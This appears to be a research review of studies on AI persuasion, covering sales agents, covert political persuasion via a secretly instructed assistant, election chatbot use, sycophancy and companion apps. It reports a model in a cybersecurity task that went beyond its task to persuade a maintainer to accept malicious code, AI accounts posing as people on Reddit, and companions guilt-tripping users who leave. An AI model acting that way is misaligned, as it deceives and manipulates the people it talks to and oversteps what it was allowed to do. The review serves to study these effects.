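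*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 real shopping websites, where people were spending their own money. The 14.8 million visitors saw either no AI agent, a sales agent called Javo, or a general-purpose model with the same interface and tools. Javo had learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations, and its training favoured replies that came before a step towards a purchase. Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), after refunds and cancellations and including visitors who never opened the chat. On the 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo sold about as well as the staff did, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation.

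Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, so these figures need independent confirmation. They are in line with an earlier trial that Tannenbaum summarises, in which Fang and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% without increasing returns. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from persuasion. An agent can also raise revenue by helping customers find what they need, such as a sofa in the right size.

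People can be much less likely to buy when they know the seller is a machine. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals (also described by Tannenbaum), Luo and colleagues found that telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still sold, so buyers may have become used to chatbots. But the Javo trial had no version without the introduction for comparison, and buying a sofa is different from renewing a loan.

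Criminals can use the same abilities. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a fraudster wins the victim's trust before asking for anything. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked.

### Health coaches have few results

Persuasive AI could do some of the most good in health coaching, but the evidence is thin. In *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training*, Silacci, Giachetti and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2024 and found only ten that qualified, seven on exercise and three on mental training. Most assessed whether people found the coach useful or engaging, or whether its advice was good. Few measured whether anyone exercised more. The review therefore doesn't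 show whether AI coaches work, though newer studies may provide better evidence.

Some researchers measure intentions instead of behaviour. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* tests a system that combines a chatbot with forecasts based on a digital model, and aims to strengthen mothers' intention to prevent childhood obesity. The study draws on a theory that behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. That is a good reason not to treat intentions as results, since a mother may intend to cook more vegetables but lack the time or a nearby shop that sells them.

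Few trials follow people for long, whatever the behaviour. The petition experiments, the Google DeepMind study and the book experiment all measured what people did within the same session. In the canvassers' donation experiment, the AI's effect on giving had disappeared when researchers followed up after four and a half months. A fading effect matters little for a petition, because a signature still counts after the signer has lost interest, but it matters a great deal for exercise or diet, where the benefit depends on people carrying on.

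### Do such small actions count?

Critics object that signing a petition takes almost no effort and that the participants were paid to take part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both points. Nobody yet knows whether the effects extend to decisions such as getting vaccinated. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention.

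The payment doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because the control group received it too and nobody earned more by signing. But it means the results apply to people who are already listening. The trials in shops avoid this problem because customers came of their own accord, but shoppers usually arrive wanting to buy something.

The actions took little effort, which is a strong reason not to extend the results to quitting smoking or changing jobs. This is less reassuring about harm, because many harmful actions are just as easy. Clicking a link in a fraudulent email takes less effort than signing a petition. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious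 code, which the maintainer could have done just by approving a change.

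## How much influence do AI systems have in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, AI systems seem to change people's political views very little. Most of the experiments that found large effects gave willing participants a chatbot and a topic to discuss. People using a chatbot at home mostly ask about things other than politics, and a passing remark changes their views much less than a sustained argument. The best evidence for this is a single field experiment (a randomised study of people using a product roughly as usual), which covered one issue and used a deliberately cautious chatbot. People talk to chatbots about politics far more just before they vote.

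### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to favour one side, as someone clumsily did with Grok. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other usual features, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited users by emailing almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

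Participants used the assistant for about four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, they secretly added an instruction to the system prompt for the assistant to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already about a topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the assistant without this instruction. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

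After eight weeks, participants answered three questions about basic income. The group of 632 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in survey experiments. The others chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On the five-point answer scale, these are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49 points. The researchers detected no effect of covert persuasion in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. They also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

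The models could persuade people about basic income. In a test before the launch, a single conversation shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The assistant could also persuade people when its instructions were secret. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. This difference fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable by nine weeks.

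### Why the effect was ten times smaller

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in separating these two steps, "receive" and "accept". Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. The eight-week experiment shows how much influence is lost at each step.

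Velez and his co-authors had expected almost everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the issue because it connects to many everyday subjects. Money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

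Some of the mentions weren't really arguments. When the assistant was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The researchers therefore also counted only the people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The secret instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect per person reached was

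0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations,

or 0.068 before rounding. The gap between the open conversation and the covert campaign then splits into two parts:

- whole gap: 0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 10.6
- people the argument never reached: 1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.0
- weaker effect on people it did reach: 0.36 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 5.3

The overall difference is the product of two factors, about two because the argument came up rarely and about five because it had less effect on the people who did hear it. Even if a company got its covert argument to every user, the argument would have only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

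One reason the covert conversations had less effect is that they contained less about basic income, typically about 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another is that people rated their views within minutes of the open conversation but perhaps weeks after a covert remark. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers added that analysis afterwards, and these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Politeness towards the researchers may also have raised the result for the open conversation, where the chatbot's aim was obvious.

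Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views didn't shift any more than the bottom third's.

### Users noticed a little

People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and felt slightly more that it was trying to persuade them, each by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised the feeling of being persuaded about twelve times as much as in the covert group, measured in standard deviations.

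Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who sense it may leave. Their evidence for this is modest. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though they had a financial reason to keep chatting. A difference of 0.13 points also doesn't show that many people noticed the persuasion.

The researchers have a stronger argument that if a company made its chatbot push harder, users would probably like it less. They took 437 real opening messages that the covert assistant had answered by bringing up basic income, and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which answers users prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs. Among the pairs where the open reply also mentioned basic income, it scored the covert reply higher in 80%.

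### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers paid people to chat and then steered them towards economic subjects. They expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

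Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the instruction restrained to avoid arousing suspicion, and they neither trained the models to persuade nor gave them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about a month, and the consent form stated that they might encounter persuasive information. A company whose customers have relied on its chatbot for years might be more persuasive.

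The participants were also unusual, since they had answered an email inviting them to try an unknown chatbot. About 51% were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, while the three states' voter rolls are 39% Democratic and 31% Republican. The researchers do not know how long the effects last, because they cancelled a planned follow-up survey once they saw how small the covert effect was.

Slanted sources seem the most important omission. The secret instruction could affect only a sentence or two, and only when the conversation gave an opening. But when a voter asks about a candidate and the answer is built on a campaign's web pages, the voter is reading all of it as the information they requested.

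### How often people bring up politics

Conversations of that kind are rare for most of the year. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election with Claude about once every

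1 ÷ (10 × 0.0051) ≈ 20 weeks.

Only about 0.01% of the conversations, roughly 25 in the whole sample, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product, using Claude to read the conversations and answer fixed questions about each one. But the eight-week experiment found something similar on a separate platform, where 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

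On Election Day in 2026, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the September share. In 2024, election-related use peaked at just over 1% of the use of Anthropic's products in the weeks before the vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2024 figure covers several weeks and includes businesses using Claude through their own software.

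A small share of conversations can still involve many people. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, about half used chatbots for something, and 8% were using them for information about the coming elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That 8% is far below the two in five who said in another survey that they had used AI to look up election information. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since Pew asked only about the 2026 elections.

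*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports what those users wanted. About three quarters wanted to know where candidates stood, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all U.S. adults, or several million people. One Californian told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by having to research 61 candidates in a single race.

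### The Reddit experiment

Participants in a field experiment usually know they are being studied, which may make them more wary. Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling participants about the study. They had GPT-4o post under anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that AI-run accounts on a Reddit forum ranked in the 98th percentile of its users at changing minds. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

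The backlash was deserved. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part or been given the chance to refuse. Anyone who replied to the supposed rape victim with their own experience was confiding in software, for a study they hadn't heard of. The basic income experiment also hid its aim from participants, but they had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasion, and the assistant never posed as a person.

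Linch agrees that the Reddit study was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't ask permission either. That is a reasonable point about the lying, which a supervised experiment would hardly allow. But the study is a poor guide to influence in general. People visit r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts never had to win anyone's attention. The invented life stories also make it impossible to tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments.

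### Campaigns and covert operations

Campaigns have to pay to get people's attention. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. However, they also found that chatbots are hard to use on a large scale.

The midterms provided an example. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign that had chatbots send text messages to voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, everyone who replies has a full conversation, and the effect is as large as the 21 points for the open conversation about basic income:

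100,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 357 votes.

The 2.1-point effect that Lin and colleagues measured for Kamala Harris in 2024 would yield about 36 votes. Between 10% and 20% of the people who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, far longer than in most experiments. So the few people who reply may be quite open to persuasion, unless they were already supporters.

Campaigns spent much more on adverts made with AI, at least $187 million according to Tadepalli, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. These are ordinary adverts with generated pictures or voices, so their results provide little evidence about chatbots.

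Covert operations have also struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five operations that had used its models. Researchers rate how far such operations spread on a six-point "Breakout Scale", and none of the five scored above 2, meaning none had gained a real following. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China, though Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

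The published cases may not be typical, since a company can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. But an operation could influence a large audience only if many people saw its content, so such an operation would be difficult to hide completely.

### What the elections of 2024 and 2026 can tell us

The Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in only 19. According to Government Technology, the institute saw no clear sign that results had departed from what the polls predicted. Bruce Schneier of Harvard says in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) that faked recordings and images don't seem to have decided any election that he and his Harvard colleague Nathan Sanders know of. Many commentators had predicted before the 2024 elections that such fakes would overwhelm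 voters, and there were some serious incidents. Calvet-Bademunt describes phone calls to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds in 2026, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for most of the AI adverts, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

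This rules out a large effect but not a small one. Polls that can miss by four points are too imprecise to show whether AI moved the result by half a point. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts. The comparisons for 2024 have the same weakness. They also mostly concern fakes aimed at a mass audience, at a time when few voters were asking chatbots about candidates.

### Will exposure grow?

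Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects persuasive AI to have limited influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad, because it is hard to get people's attention and to shift views they already hold. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supports this with decades of research on older media. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

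Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty and personal circumstances matter far more to voters than any message. They see the alarm about AI as the latest in a long series of panics about new technology. They worry that this alarm could itself lower trust in elections and distract from older threats, such as laws that keep people from voting and politicians who lie.

Tadepalli writes in the subtitle of his essay that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to laboratory results. He places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader, though he is only moderately confident and is using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and holding a crowd's attention.

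Others expect the attention problem to shrink because people are starting to take their questions to chatbots themselves. Bailey and Torres think chatbots will inevitably affect elections as they replace search engines. Hendrix (2026) notes that millions of people already use them for election information. Velez and his co-authors, whose results the sceptics can cite, also accept that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely on AI for more of their lives.

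The two sides are partly discussing different situations. The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns unsolicited messages to people who would rather be doing something else, whereas a voter who asks a chatbot for help is already paying attention. The finding about covert remarks applies less well in that case, since the chatbot can discuss the election at length without seeming to change the subject.

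How much this matters probably depends on the contest. Few people will let a chatbot choose their president. But Anthropic found that in judicial races and on ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or decide for them. Voters often know little about these contests and may have no party label to guide them, which makes them more like basic income than like a presidential election. If the 3% of adults who want voting suggestions all consulted chatbots that openly argued for the same side of a ballot measure, and the effect were as large as for basic income, the result would shift by about

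0.03 × 21 ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

This is close to the upper limit, because some of those voters would already agree with the chatbot and others would have forgotten its argument by the time they voted. An effect this large would also require rival companies' chatbots to lean the same way, which could happen if they drew on a shared source like the Ballot Brief.

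## What do flattering and companion chatbots do to people over months of use?

After a few weeks with a flattering or affectionate chatbot, people tend to be more attached to it or more willing to confide in it, and slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. On average, they aren't measurably lonelier or in worse mental health. These findings come from randomised trials, the longest of which lasted four weeks. Two studies followed users for a year and found that heavier users were worse off, but neither can show that the chatbot was the cause.

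### Influence that nobody asked for

A chatbot can influence its users without being told to. Suppose Maya stops speaking to her flatmate after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether she was right. Post-training rewards replies that people rate highly, so the chatbot is likely to take her side. If the company also trains on its users' ratings, a thumbs-up from Maya strengthens that tendency.

People seem to prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9% better than a non-flattering model's, and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one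 challenging, and 54.6% liked the sycophantic one best. Those people mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who preferred another chatbot to say their favourite gave the most useful advice.

Memory lets a chatbot tailor its replies. After a conversation, a model can summarise what the user said, and software can add the summary to the hidden text the chatbot receives next time. When Maya comes back a week later, the chatbot can ask how things are with her flatmate. This may improve its advice, but it also helps the chatbot agree with her in terms she finds convincing.

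Companies can also profit from users' attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) explains that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. A company that keeps whichever version of its companion has the longest sessions may end up with a clingy character, even if nobody designed it to be clingy.

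### Feeling more in the right

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the writer of every post. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their past with a model for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that didn't endorse what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

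Some of that difference may come from the other model making people doubt themselves. Participants only stated their intentions, straight after a single conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer of them apologised. Some people also apologise too readily, and hearing that they were right might do them good.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent just as much time with other people.

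The researchers think the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Feeling understood by the AI didn't make people more open to being wrong, although support from friends often does. The two groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing.

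An everyday chatbot might have a smaller effect. The researchers chose topics where flattery was likely to be bad for people, and they had a second model strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. A normal assistant falls somewhere between the flattering and neutral versions.

### Friendliness in measured doses

The most detailed trial of affectionate chatbots is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers wanted to vary a chatbot's friendliness the way a drug trial varies a dose. They found a direction in the internal numbers of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulating emotions, claiming life experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added some amount of this direction while the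 model was working:

new activation = original activation + λ × relationship-seeking direction.

Positive values of λ make the model friendlier, negative values make it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. The researchers made five versions, with λ ranging from −1 to +1, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The friendlier versions made people more attached. Compared with the colder versions, they raised people's sadness when conversations ended by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, their sense of being understood by 10.3 points, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. A single conversation did not raise that intention a month later.

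But the friendlier versions also became less appealing. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. Their rating then fell by 0.17 points per session, while the rating of the colder versions rose by 0.19. By the twentieth session, the lead was about

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points.

Companies usually train models on preferences collected from single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing, so they will tend to make their models friendlier than users would choose after a month.

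The effects on attachment peaked at around λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers also had another model score 100 commercial and open models for the same behaviour, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28. Ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individual users and found that 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one. This is a reason for concern, although sadness when a chat ends is much less serious than addiction.

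After four weeks, emotional and social health were about the same in people who had used the friendly version and people who had used the cold one. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects within a month, whether good or bad.

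Coldness also had a drawback. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The first trials of memory in chatbots found mostly small effects, although many people expect it to make chatbots much more influential. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot that had no information about them, another used one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

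People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, and personalisation didn't speed this up. Memory may have made people more open, since the number of personal details they revealed rose fastest in the group whose chatbot remembered them. However, these participants didn't report sharing more than the others. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

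Participants with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice after the first session. The researchers suggest that people found it intrusive for a chatbot to know so much so soon. This can't fully explain the result, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember. But it had been instructed to personalise its replies, which may have put people off.

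After five days, people whose chatbot had a memory, or no personal information, felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire felt as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers guess that a chatbot that recites facts from a form may seem more obviously like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. The study had no group without a chatbot to show how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

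Kirk and colleagues also gave half their participants a chatbot with memory for four weeks. People clearly noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but the memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing. This fits the British finding that personal data add little to political persuasion. But a chatbot learns far less about someone from a month of short chats than from a year of them confiding in it, and nobody has run a trial that long.

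### Goodbyes

Some companion apps pressure users who try to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat for four rounds and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people judged whether the companion's answer was emotionally manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. They found manipulation in 59% of the answers on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

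The test doesn't show that anyone at these companies designed the answers. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, for instance, and a character meant to be possessive will act that way.

The researchers then tested whether such answers work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how long they stayed on average and how many more messages they sent.

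| The companion's answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other answers made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. Among those who replied to a manipulative answer, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who assured the companion, "You have been more than enough."

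These tactics may hurt the companies that use them. In a further experiment, they made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. Hinting that the companion had one more thing to say did less damage, so companies have the most reason to keep that tactic. All the participants had used their companion for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no detectable effect on them, but it might well work on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

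### Does AI friendship make people lonely?

Many people now use AI for company. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI as a companion did not lack friends. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, most people who had sought company or emotional support from AI had used general assistants like ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

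The young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others. This doesn't show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to try it. Take 1,000 invented teenagers, 300 of them lonely, and suppose that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the rest use a companion that has no effect on anybody. The share of lonely people would then be

- among users: 150 ÷ (150 + 175) ≈ 46%
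- among non-users: 150 ÷ (150 + 525) ≈ 22%

Users would be twice as likely to be lonely even though the companion had no effect. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. Gallup's researchers say their survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a review on an app maker's website, reports that people who used chatbots more for company were lonelier later, and that lonelier people later used them more. If both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, but a third factor, such as gradually developing depression, could produce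 the same pattern.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. In standard deviations, the size of this indirect link is the product of its two steps:

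−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

The effect is very small. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with others and final wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who loses touch with friends may then turn to a chatbot. How intensively people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

### What the loneliness trials found

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and so far their results have been less worrying. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games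 had proved more habit-forming. With only 183 participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

A larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI is often cited as evidence of harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they started. But participants chose how long to chat, so this comparison, like a survey, can't show that longer use caused the differences. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT or the holiday season caused those changes.

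The trial did randomly assign the topic and whether people typed or spoke. People who had to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who spoke were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage disappeared among heavy users.

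Companion chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Moen reports experiments in which a short session eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier versions improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The benefit looks smaller when compared with that of talking to another person. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, described in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), new university students sent daily messages for two weeks to either a chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who wrote to a student and by about 2% among those who wrote to the chatbot, which was no more than among students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking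 to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt almost as understood by a sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, though feeling understood may not be enough to make someone less lonely.

But a fellow student isn't always available. The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued their AI partners because they answered at any hour, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening others. These advantages are real for someone having a panic attack at three in the morning, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. But the same qualities also drew the interviewees deeper into the relationship.

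Trials like these are also too small to detect rare harms. Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users, and an average across healthy volunteers can't show whether a chatbot contributed to such a death. Suppose that a companion caused a serious crisis in one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial with 2,000 users would include no such case is

0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

If a companion chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, it would cause 10,000 crises among 100 million users. A trial too small to reliably detect that harm would be just as likely to miss the benefit of a chatbot that prevented crises at the same rate.

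## Why is the research scattered, and what does that cost?

Research on persuasive AI is scattered because at least seven disciplines study it, each with its own questions, measures and journals. As a result, there is no single estimate of how persuasive AI is. Reviewers who tried to calculate one could combine only a handful of studies, and both alarmed and sceptical commentators can cite real experiments that support their views.

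### Seven ways to study one chatbot

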